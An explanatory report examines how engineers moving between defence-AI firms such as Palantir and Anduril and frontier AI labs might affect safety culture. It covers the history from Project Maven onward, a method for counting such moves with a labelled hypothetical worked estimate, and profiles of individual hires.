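# Engineers moving between defence-AI firms and frontier AI labs, and the effect on safety culture

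## The firms, the kinds of move and what safety culture means

Some engineers and managers who build artificial intelligence (AI) for armed forces later take jobs at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some people move the other way. People disagree about whether these moves change how carefully the model builders treat danger, and direct evidence is scarce. The public record covers contracts, protests and company rules, but rarely what a particular hire did after arriving.

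A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five matter most here. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the models behind it, and Anthropic sells the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit, builds Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds models largely for its own apps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and makes the chatbot Grok.

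A defence-AI firm is a company whose main or founding business is software, data or autonomous systems for military and intelligence customers. Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that analysts and commanders can act on it. It started in 2003 with tools for American counterterrorism, and government customers still brought in 54% of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017, sells autonomous weapons, including drones and submarines, that run on its Lattice software, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. Helsing, a German company, sells European forces AI software for military aircraft and its own strike drones. Scale AI, which sells labelled training data and model testing, fits the definition least well. It began by labelling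 images for self-driving cars and has had frontier labs among its big customers, but its military work puts it in the group.

Defence-AI firms and frontier labs are connected even before anybody changes jobs. Palantir's AI product connects its customers to other companies' language models, and Claude reached classified settings largely through Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A Palantir engineer may have worked with a lab's model for years before joining the lab.

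### Four kinds of move

Moves from a defence-AI firm to a lab are the most direct concern, because engineers bring their habits with them. Many of these habits come from working as a forward-deployed engineer, a role Palantir made common, in which the engineer works inside a customer's organisation and adapts the product there. Palantir tells investors that its people "embed" with users to experience their problems firsthand. Engineers trained this way learn to treat the customer's problem as the thing to solve, which is a good reason for a lab to hire them and also roughly what the critics worry about.

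Moves from a lab to a defence-AI firm can also affect the lab, though less visibly. The leaver is no longer there to raise objections or insist on precautions, and colleagues who hope to make the same move may become reluctant to annoy a possible future employer.

Moves from government to a lab (by officers, officials and intelligence staff) are useful mainly as a comparison. Like defence-firm engineers, former officials often have a security clearance (government permission to see classified information), which carries lasting duties of secrecy, but they have not usually spent their careers selling to the military. So if labs change in the same way after hiring former officials as after hiring Palantir engineers, the likelier cause is exposure to military work in general rather than anything specific to defence-AI firms.

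In part-time service, one person holds a post on both sides at once. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the US Army has sworn in four technology executives, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It also gives examples of people who moved from firms to government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the Under Secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. Such appointments are relevant to how the government buys, but they are not evidence about who works at the labs.

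"Revolving door" is the usual name for repeated movement of people between organisations whose interests may conflict. Institutional fusion is broader and covers ties, such as shared ownership, staff, contracts or board members, that make two organisations act partly as one. Employers and governments have two standard remedies for such conflicts. Recusal means standing aside from a decision in which a person has a present or past interest. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving one job during which a person may not do certain work in the next.

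### Safety culture, from Chernobyl to the labs

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined it in 1986 in a report on that year's Chernobyl accident. The term came into wide use before anyone had clearly defined it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve.

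The group expected everyone who read its description of a good safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already". Because nobody can inspect an attitude, it proposed to judge attitudes by their "tangible manifestations". These include whether the written policy puts safety above production schedules, whether staff report their own errors or hide them to avoid penalties, and whether a separate internal unit scrutinises safety and reports to senior management.

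Chernobyl shows why these are sensible things to look for. Soviet experts at first blamed the operators almost entirely. In 1992 the IAEA group revised its account and put more weight on the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. The operators had certainly acted badly. When they could not reach the power level their test plan required, they changed the plan on the spot and carried on. But in 1983 staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered that inserting the control rods, which were meant to stop the nuclear reaction, could increase it in a reactor of this type. Nobody corrected the fault or followed up the warning. Chernobyl's staff also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad. No independent safety body had ever examined the condition the operators put the reactor in that night.

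Safety culture, when applied to AI, means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger when doing so means giving something up. The failures at Chernobyl suggest where an outsider should look for it.

The improvised test corresponds to a lab's safety practice, which is what the lab observably does about risk: the tests it runs, the limits it sets and the releases it delays. Outsiders can compare this conduct with two kinds of document that labs publish. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab commits to test for and what it commits to do if it finds them. A usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with the lab's models.

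The Ignalina warning that no one acted on corresponds to a failure of disclosure norms, meaning what a lab's staff expect to publish or report about models, tests, incidents and customers. The missing outside review corresponds to a safety team's lack of independence. An independent team can investigate, object and stop a release without needing the consent of those who gain from it.

A lab could pass these checks and still have a poor safety culture, because, as the nuclear group itself warned, good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Safety culture is also easy to confuse with the ethics of military work, which is a separate question. A lab may be careful or careless about testing its models and holding back those that test badly, whether or not it takes military contracts. The two questions overlap when a military customer's wishes affect what the lab tests, publishes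 or can refuse.

### From Project Maven to the classified networks

Defence money built much of Silicon Valley, but from the 1990s its younger companies found consumers more profitable than the Pentagon. Edward Snowden's revelations of government spying in 2013 deepened their distrust of the government. In 2015 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford to ask for a reconciliation and announced a Pentagon office in the Valley. Google was among those who responded, and in September 2017 it signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, under which the Defense Department used Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business,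 told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

The protest achieved less than people often remember. Within a week Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but in them it also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and later Anthropic continued the work on Maven, which is now a permanent military programme. Practical obstacles, as well as conscience, kept the two sides apart. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that its contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles. However, Bowne studied the people who sign contracts, and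 Maven had already shown that executives and engineers could want different things.

The return to military work was quick once it began. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 with Palantir's tools for classified use, and that December OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on defence against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build military prototypes. Biddle (2026) later obtained the contracts' terms through a lawsuit and reported them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks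 AI Agreements*). Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, was not among them.

Google's staff protested again, but this time management did not back down. Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that close to 600 employees signed an open letter, a number that later grew to about a thousand. A change of heart is not the only possible reason this protest was smaller than the earlier one. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told the reporter that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know the contract existed. None of these explanations depends on hires from defence-AI firms, so any claim that such hires made Google more compliant has to be weighed against them.

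### What people expect defence hires to bring

Critics expect engineers from defence-AI firms to bring haste, secrecy and deference to the customer. Palantir advertises software that can be ready in days, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Secrecy comes with classified work. Biddle had to sue for the 2025 contracts, and many of the pages were heavily redacted. On deference, Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Critics argue that someone who has spent years pleasing this customer will see a refusal as a defect to fix and a delay as a failure.

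That last step is an inference. The evidence for it covers what the Pentagon wants and what the labs signed, but the labs could have signed the same terms with no defence veterans on staff. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that Silicon Valley and its investors taught the Pentagon their own taste for speed and risk. If Schwarz is right, haste spread from the tech industry to the military, and a lab would probably not need Anduril's engineers to learn it.

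Defence hires could instead strengthen a lab's safety culture by bringing security skill and strict engineering. A lab has to keep its models from foreign intelligence services, and few people have done this kind of work outside classified settings. Engineers who have built weapons have also had to plan for failures that kill people, which most software engineers never do. Palantir describes controls that limit access to data by role, time and purpose, logs that let auditors trace misuse, and points at which a human must review what an AI system does. It also employs a team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to work on privacy and civil liberties. People used to such controls might well find a lab's habits lax and tighten them.

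This evidence does not establish the conclusion either. Palantir wrote that description for investors, and much of it covers features that customers can use. It does not show that a Palantir engineer has ever delayed a delivery over safety concerns. Security and independence are also different skills, because an engineer can protect a model from theft without opposing management but usually has to oppose management to stop a release.

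Both expectations could be right about the same person. A security engineer from a defence-AI firm might reduce the number of people who can copy a model, which would clearly improve safety practice. The same engineer might also insist that test results go only to those with a need to know, so that a colleague who would have spotted a problem never sees them. Safety practice at Ignalina also worked in one respect, because the engineers there did find the fault in the rods.

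## How to count the moves

Nobody appears to have published a count of moves between defence-AI firms and frontier labs. Investors, data firms and journalists have counted moves between labs, and Georgetown University researchers have counted moves between defence contractors and Big Tech, but none of them looked at moves between, for example, Palantir and OpenAI. The closest substitute may be *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026), a newsletter article that ranks by popularity the employers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire from. A place on that ranking would show that a firm is an important source of hires, but not how many people came from it.

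Anyone who wants to know the number of moves has to count them. Much of the work is making decisions before the search starts, and different decisions can easily double or halve the count.

### Deciding what to count

The count starts with a fixed list of firms on each side. Whoever does the counting should write the list down before looking at any careers, because it is tempting to add a firm later when an interesting person turns out to have worked there. Palantir, Anduril, Helsing and Scale AI on one side and the five labs on the other make a reasonable start, although some of these names cause trouble:

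- Scale AI also has civilian customers, so an engineer who moved from there to OpenAI may never have touched military work. It is safest to give the result both with and without Scale.
- LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI unit separately from the rest of Meta, which is why the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) left it out of a comparison of labs.
- SpaceX, xAI's parent, has military customers of its own. A profile that reads "SpaceX" could belong to a rocket engineer or to someone who trains Grok, and the merger made them colleagues without either of them changing jobs.

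Six months in each job is a sensible minimum for counting a move, since somebody who left Anduril after eight weeks probably did not absorb much of how it works. Interns should be counted separately for the same reason. Contractors should be too, because a person who labelled images for Scale AI from home may well list Scale as an employer.

People who pass through a third employer are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer leaves Palantir, spends two years at a start-up and then joins Anthropic. This engineer appears in a count of everyone at Anthropic who ever worked at Palantir, but not in a count of direct moves. Direct moves are the better measure of whether a lab recruits from defence firms. The "ever worked" count is more useful for studying safety culture, because habits can survive the job in between, which sometimes reinforces them. The Lowdown Blog (2025) describes a data-analysis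 start-up, Hex Technologies, whose founders came from Palantir and recruited other Palantir alumni. A lab that hired from Hex could take on several Palantir-trained engineers without a single direct move. A time limit on the "ever worked" count, perhaps ten years since the defence job, would exclude people who left defence work too long ago for it to have much influence.

A count of defence hires should also include every job, not just research, and record each person's job title. The newest large count of movement between labs, by the British data company Zeki Data, covers 20,900 people at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, Zeki found 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki left out managers, executives and customer-facing staff.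 That makes sense for a study of who builds the models, but applying the same rule to Palantir's forward-deployed engineers, who work with customers, would exclude many of the people a defence count needs to include.

### Collecting and checking the careers

Most career histories come from LinkedIn, either directly or through companies such as Revelio Labs and Live Data Technologies that collect and sell them. The obvious method is to search for people who list both a defence-AI firm and a lab. It also helps to start with a roster of people known to work at the lab and look up each one. Sherwood News did this for OpenAI, using the letter that staff signed in 2023 to support Sam Altman after the board fired him as chief executive. The letter supplied 702 names, nearly the whole company at the time, and Live Data Technologies then traced their later employment.

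The next step is to remove duplicates. Some people have two profiles, some leave and return, and many list each promotion as a new position. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023), the Georgetown study, used data on 14.5 million technical positions that belonged to only 6.4 million people. Its tables also count a person again at every change of job, which is fine for counting moves but would distort a count of how many people at a lab have a defence background. The final list should therefore have one row per person, with that person's moves listed inside it.

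Precision and recall show how far to trust that list. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, which the counter can estimate by reading a sample of the profiles closely. Recall is the share of real cases that the search found. To estimate it, the counter can use another source, such as conference biographies or a staff roster, to identify people who made the move, then check how many of them the search found.

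A count also needs a denominator, but even the labs' total headcounts are uncertain. The Information found about 630 former Meta employees among the roughly 3,000 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer on LinkedIn, or about a fifth. Its reporter Palazzolo (2026) later put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500, while the jobs site TrueUp puts it at 7,000. Dividing the same 630 people by 7,000 would put former Meta staff at only 9% of the company. The Information avoided this mismatch by taking both numbers from LinkedIn, so that people without profiles were missing from both.

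### What the published counts can lend

SignalFire's comparison of the labs is a good model for reporting moves because it covers both directions. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. A count of forty engineers moving from Palantir to a lab could reflect a drain on Palantir or an even exchange, depending on whether two or forty moved the other way. SignalFire also stated the limits of its data. It left out xAI, which was too new for the period it studied (2023 to 2024), and warned that people write their own LinkedIn profiles and get dates wrong.

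SignalFire did not publish the numbers of people behind its ratios. Eight to one could mean 80 people against 10, or 8 against 1. In the second case, one more departure from Anthropic to OpenAI would have halved the ratio. The ratios also depend on the labs' sizes, since a larger lab has more people to lose, as SignalFire conceded about DeepMind. SignalFire is an investment firm with about $3 billion under management, and it uses the same database to help the start-ups it backs hire, so it has a commercial reason to publish striking findings from the data. The next year's edition, SignalFire (2026), has no new lab-to-lab ratios.

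Business Insider made a more recent count, for OpenAI alone, in 2026 with data from Live Data Technologies. According to Briefly's summary, *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, Google supplied roughly a quarter of OpenAI's hires, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half of those in the last three years. Retellings are not always reliable. For example, Yu's guide to jobs at OpenAI credits the half to Meta, Apple and Microsoft without Google. Yu says the sample was 1,300 LinkedIn profiles from January 2023 to March 2026. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 4,000 in that time, so the sample covers less than half of the people it hired.

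More than half of the hires came from outside those four companies, and an unknown number of them may have come from defence-AI firms. The figures on leavers are slightly more informative. The leavers in the sample went to more than 150 organisations, but only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab (a start-up that builds AI models) took more than 15 each, so no defence-AI firm did. However, the published figures would look the same if Palantir, Anduril and Helsing had each taken a dozen.

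The Georgetown study is the only one of these that deals with defence. Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan carried it out for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre on technology and national security. They used Revelio Labs data on LinkedIn positions in the United States, keeping only technical positions that began between 1998 and 2021. They sorted employers into sectors, including the Defense Department, defence contractors, and a Big Tech group of Meta, Apple, Amazon, Netflix, Google and Microsoft.

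Gehlhaus and colleagues' most quoted finding is that over 75% of technical workers' moves into or out of the Defense Department were departures, whereas most sectors gained about as many people as they lost. The method probably exaggerates this imbalance because it records an arrival only when a person comes from a job in another sector. Someone who joins the army from school and later moves to a software company is counted as a departure but never as an arrival. Gehlhaus and colleagues also note that some staff may not list a defence job on LinkedIn until they have left it, which has the same effect.

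The study's figures on defence contractors are closer to the question here. It recorded 7,823 moves from contractors to Big Tech and 1,810 in the other direction. Contractors supplied 3.3% of the people Big Tech hired from other sectors but, by the study's own totals, held about 4.8% of the technical positions outside Big Tech. They therefore supplied about two-thirds as many people as their size would predict. The study's most useful idea is to compare a sector's share of hires with its share of available workers, because a number of hires means little unless we know how many to expect.

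The two-thirds figure may not apply to the labs. The data stop in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded and before ChatGPT was released, so they predate nearly all of the present labs' growth. The Big Tech group also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The contractor group consists of companies that LinkedIn files under aerospace or defence, plus 50 large American contractors. It leaves out many newer suppliers and, because the study covers only American jobs, nearly all of Helsing's jobs. Palantir, which Revelio Labs classes as an information technology company, may have been counted as software.

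The older contractors were also geographically far from Big Tech. Nearly three-quarters of Big Tech's technical staff worked around Seattle and San Francisco, while the contractors' largest centre was Washington, D.C. A former Palantir engineer quoted by The Lowdown Blog said the company hired people who already had offers from Google and Facebook. If that is typical, Palantir's engineers are likely to move to the labs more readily than the older contractors' engineers moved to Big Tech.

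A count should record each person's earlier employers as well as the most recent one. In the study, Defense Department staff made 1,525 moves straight to Big Tech and 19,443 to contractors, so a former officer may reach a lab by way of a defence firm. Recording only the defence firm would make it harder to compare government hires with defence-industry hires.

### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. A lab employs 4,000 people, and a search for staff who have worked at a defence-AI firm returns 60 profiles. A hand check shows that 90% of the matches are correct. The counter also has a list of 30 people who are known to have made the move, and the search found 21 of them, or 70%. The estimate then takes three steps:

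- 60 × 0.90 = 54 correct matches
- 54 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 77 people, after allowing for those the search missed
- 77 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 1.9% of the staff

Suppose that 2% of the people in the lab's hiring pool work at defence-AI firms. If the lab paid no attention to where people came from, it would have about 80 people from those firms, though chance could easily move that number by 15 or so either way. An estimate of 77 means the lab hires from defence-AI firms at about the expected rate.

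The estimate is less exact than it looks. The test included only 30 people, and finding 21 of them is consistent with a true recall between about 52% and 83%. The pool share is even less certain, because someone has to decide who counts as a possible hire.

| Assumption | People | Share of staff | Compared with the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 77 | 1.9% | about equal |
| Recall is 83% | 65 | 1.6% | 0.8 times |
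| Recall is 52% | 104 | 2.6% | 1.3 times |
| Defence-AI firms hold 1% of the pool | 77 | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| Defence-AI firms hold 4% of the pool | 77 | 1.9% | half |

An honest report would give the result as "between 65 and 104 people, most likely about 77" and define the pool. The conclusion depends more on the pool than on the search. With the same 77 people, a critic could use a broad pool to claim that the lab favours defence engineers, and the lab could use a narrow pool to claim that it avoids them.

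For a fair comparison, the pool should contain the same kinds of job as the count. Palantir had 4,784 employees in June 2026, by Revelio Labs' estimate, but only 2,194 were engineers, so comparing a lab's engineers with Palantir's whole workforce would more than double Palantir's weight in the pool. If the count includes everyone who ever worked at a defence-AI firm, the pool has to include former employees too, or the lab will seem to favour people from these firms more than it does.

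Repeating the calculation for each type of job also helps. SignalFire found that forward-deployed engineers' share of engineering jobs has risen by 30%, and Palantir is an obvious place to look for people with that experience. A lab could hire from Palantir at the expected rate overall but at several times that rate for this one role, because it needs the skill. Job adverts offer a rough check, although they show whom a lab wants to hire, not whom it hired. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports a fast increase in adverts for roles that bring products to customers.

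### How counts go wrong

Staff with security clearances are among the most important people to count, but they often hide their profiles or describe their work so vaguely that a search misses them. This lowers recall, and the test for recall may not detect the problem, because people who appear in conference biographies are also the most likely to have a full LinkedIn profile. If the true recall in the worked example were 50%, the lab would have 108 people from defence-AI firms, or 2.7% of its staff.

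Secrecy can also make the flow look more one-sided than it is. An engineer who leaves classified work for a lab may fill in the missing years on their profile, while one who leaves a lab for classified work may stop updating theirs. A ratio like SignalFire's, applied to Palantir and OpenAI, could then show many engineers moving to OpenAI and hardly any moving the other way, even if the two flows were equal.

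The label "ex-Palantir" creates the opposite problem, because it covers many people who never did military work. Nearly half of Palantir's revenue comes from companies. The engineer whom The Lowdown Blog quotes spent the last two years at Palantir helping to build a system that monitors oil wells for BP. Some people who claim the label may never have worked at Palantir. In December 2025, 5,418 LinkedIn users said they worked there, according to the investment-data site AltIndex. That is 22% more than Revelio Labs' estimate of Palantir's staff for that quarter, though outdated profiles could explain much of the gap.

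The remedy is to read each profile and mark it as defence, commercial or unknown. If 30 of the 77 people in the example clearly did defence work, 20 clearly did not, and 27 have unclear profiles, the lab has between 30 and 57 people with defence experience, or 0.8% to 1.4% of its staff. That range is wide, but unlike the figure of 77, it estimates the size of the group that critics and defenders are arguing about.

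Lists compiled from news reports have a different weakness, because journalists write about people readers have heard of. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, which draws on such reports, lists just 14 researchers who moved between labs from January 2025 to August 2026, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper. The Information, using LinkedIn, found 630 former Meta employees at OpenAI alone. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that few ordinary moves are reported. A list of defence hires compiled from news reports would probably contain executives, founders and former officials, but few of the engineers who work on the models or with customers.

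## Who has moved and into which jobs

How much someone who moves can influence safety depends heavily on the job they take. A head of research can decide whether a safety experiment gets staff and computing time. A security chief decides who can copy a model but usually not whether the lab releases it, and a head of government sales may have no say in either. Labs rarely publish who has the authority to delay or stop a release, so the last column of this table is inferred from job titles and descriptions. The last three people in the table came from government and are included for comparison.

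| Person | Earlier posts | Later post | Date | Likely decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob McGrew | Palantir: second engineer, later head of engineering | OpenAI: research, finally as chief research officer | 2016 to September 2024 | Which research the lab pursues, and with whom |
| Summer Yue | Scale AI | Meta: director of alignment and safety research | In post by February 2026 | Which safety research her staff pursue |
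| Julian Michael | Scale AI: head of its safety lab | Meta: safety, evaluation and alignment | After April 2025 | How to test models |
| Felix Binder | Scale AI | Meta: research scientist, alignment team | Unknown | Own research |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Palantir: vice president; Meta: product director | OpenAI: vice president of product policy | Until January 2026 | What users may do with the models |
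| Dane Stuckey | Government and intelligence work; Palantir: security chief | OpenAI: joint security chief | October 2024 | Who can reach models, code and data |
| Joseph Larson | Palantir; Project Maven; Anduril | OpenAI: head of government | July 2025 | Which government work to seek, and what to offer |
| Northslope's founders | Palantir | OpenAI's deployment company | Deal agreed July 2026 | How customers' systems use the models |
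| Paul Nakasone | Army general; head of the National Security Agency | OpenAI: board member | June 2024 | A vote on the board |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI: senior counselor | November 2026 | Advice only |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | OpenAI: head of corporate security | August 2025 | Physical and staff security |

### Research and safety

Bob McGrew probably had more influence over a frontier lab than any other Palantir veteran. Palantir hired him as its second engineer, according to Lonsdale (2023) in *Ep 66* of the podcast *American Optimist*. He built its first products for intelligence agencies and went on to lead its engineering. He then tried to start a robotics company and got as far as a robot that could play checkers, as he recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He joined OpenAI part-time in 2016 and full-time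 in 2017, and worked on the GPT models and ChatGPT. He was chief research officer when he left. Palazzolo and Huang, in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage*, report that staff learned of his departure at the same time as those of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Barret Zoph, who led the later stages of model training.

McGrew's career fits poorly with the theory that defence veterans pull a lab towards military work. OpenAI's rules explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*. By then he had worked there full-time for about seven years. He may have argued for or against dropping the ban, or stayed out of the matter, but having him in a senior role did not bring military work quickly. He became an officer in the Army's reserve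 unit for technology executives only after he had left OpenAI, Euronews (2025) reported. He has since co-founded Arda, a start-up that applies AI to manufacturing, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*.

Ryan Beiermeister is harder to classify. At Palantir she led development of Gotham, the company's analysis platform for military, intelligence and civil agencies. She then ran product teams at Meta and later joined OpenAI. Her profile at Founders Fund, the investment firm where she is now a partner, describes the OpenAI job as "leading AI safety work". Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a conference biography, describes her more specifically as vice president of product policy, leading the policies and enforcement systems for responsible use. That role gave her authority over the usage policy, which is different from running tests for dangerous capabilities,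 although the Founders Fund wording could easily lead someone to record it that way.

She also appears to be the only documented example of a Palantir veteran opposing a product inside a frontier lab. Beiermeister spoke out against an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. According to TechSpot, OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She has denied the accusation. TechSpot also relays reports that her dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised.

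This example counts somewhat against the expectation that people from Palantir defer to whoever wants the product. But it involves only one person, and sexual content is very different from the dangers that safety frameworks address. The products she oversaw at Meta also included election integrity, public health and youth safety, and someone who had spent years on youth safety might well object to an adult mode whatever they had done before.

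The largest documented group of hires went into safety research and came from Scale AI. Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) reported that Meta had taken at least six people from Scale for its safety and evaluations team, the same summer that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. One recruit, Julian Michael, was still head of Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab in April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian MICHAEL* (2025). Michael now does similar work at Meta and is particularly interested in debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge. Felix Binder, also formerly of Scale, works on the alignment team at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and studies how to shape a model's character early in training, according to a profile from MATS, a programme that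 trains safety researchers. Summer Yue, who also worked at Scale, is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026).

Michael and Binder describe work on testing, overseeing and shaping models and do not mention military contracts, so there is little reason to think they brought defence habits to Meta. Meta seems to have hired them because they knew how to evaluate models, and their former employer's sales to the Pentagon seem incidental.

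OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from a safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). The head of preparedness is responsible for seeing that the company develops and deploys its systems safely and prepares for the risks.

### Security

Dane Stuckey worked in digital forensics and security for companies, government and the intelligence community for more than ten years before joining Palantir as a detection engineer in 2014, according to Mint's *Who is Dane Stuckey, OpenAI’s new Security Executive?*. He rose to chief information security officer at Palantir and moved to the same post at OpenAI in October 2024. He shared the post with Matt Knight, who already worked at OpenAI and had been promoted the month before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir*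 (2024). SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* describes Stuckey simply as CISO.

Mint also reports TechCrunch's suggestion that the appointment could signal closer relations with the Defense Department. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had a valuable secret to protect and hired someone who had run security at a company with secret customers. Stuckey's announcement supports both readings, since he wrote of protecting hundreds of millions of users and of enabling "democratic institutions to maximally benefit from these technologies". The two purposes are hard to separate even in principle, because the controls that keep thieves out also help a supplier qualify for government work.

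A security chief can affect safety research without having authority over it. Restricting access to a model makes it harder to steal, but can also reduce the number of colleagues who can examine it and notice problems. There is no public information about whether Stuckey's arrival at OpenAI had either effect.

### Government sales: Joseph Larson

Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government, has moved repeatedly between the defence industry and the Pentagon. He started as an antitrust and bankruptcy lawyer at Sidley Austin and later worked at Palantir. Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*, a biography from an events organiser for government contractors, describes him as a "Deployment Strategist" there who supported defence and intelligence missions, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists him as Palantir's head of AI policy and strategy. He may have done both jobs, but he would have learned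 rather different things from working with customers than from leading policy.

Between 2016 and 2019 Larson was deputy chief of Project Maven at the Pentagon. He held the post as a Marine reservist on active duty, according to Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*. He was therefore a senior official at Google's customer in 2018, when Google's employees forced the company to let its Maven contract lapse.

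Larson then headed business operations at Tulco Labs, a private equity firm that applied machine learning to regulated industries, and worked at Anduril as a senior director on command-and-control and battle-management systems. In 2021 he returned to the Pentagon as a civilian to run Project Maven. In June 2022 he became the Pentagon's first deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare, and oversaw the creation of its generative AI task force, Task Force Lima. He left in 2024 and returned to Anduril as senior vice president and chief of staff. Anduril has also worked on Maven, and Larson's biographies do not mention whether he recused himself from decisions about the company while he was at the Pentagon.

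Joseph Larson joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to his Wash100 profile, which is connected with an annual award for leaders in government contracting. As vice president and head of government, he manages the company's dealings with local, state, federal and foreign governments. The published descriptions of his job give him no role in testing models or approving releases, so his influence on safety is more likely to be indirect. He can learn early what government customers want, such as the military's wish for models that seldom refuse a request, and either press the lab to provide it or persuade the customer to accept less.

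Larson joined the board of Arkenstone Defense as lead independent director while keeping his OpenAI job. Arkenstone announced the appointment on 21 July 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company helps commercial companies meet the requirements for selling to the US government, with services that include payroll, personnel security and accreditation. The seat does not count as a move to a defence-AI firm, because Arkenstone does not build AI for armed forces, but it gives him responsibilities to a company whose clients want to sell to some of the same agencies as OpenAI.

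He is also still a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve, serving as an intelligence officer with a staff training programme at Quantico, Virginia. He holds this post while selling AI to the government and overseeing a company that helps others become government suppliers. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for such overlaps, and the overlap alone is not evidence that he has used one role to benefit another.

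Larson has spent years in both defence firms and government, so his career makes it hard to separate the influence of one from that of the other. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Stuckey. If OpenAI became more accommodating to the military after Larson arrived, an observer could not tell whether the influence came from Anduril or the Pentagon, or whether OpenAI had already decided to sell more and hired him to do so.

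### Deployment teams

A lab can also acquire Palantir-trained people by buying the company they work for. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which supplies business customers with forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI owns most of it and controls it. The new company's first purchase, the consulting firm Tomoro, was to bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, according to OpenAI (2026). In July it agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that the deal would bring the total to hundreds of forward-deployed engineers and that the strategy mirrors Palantir's.

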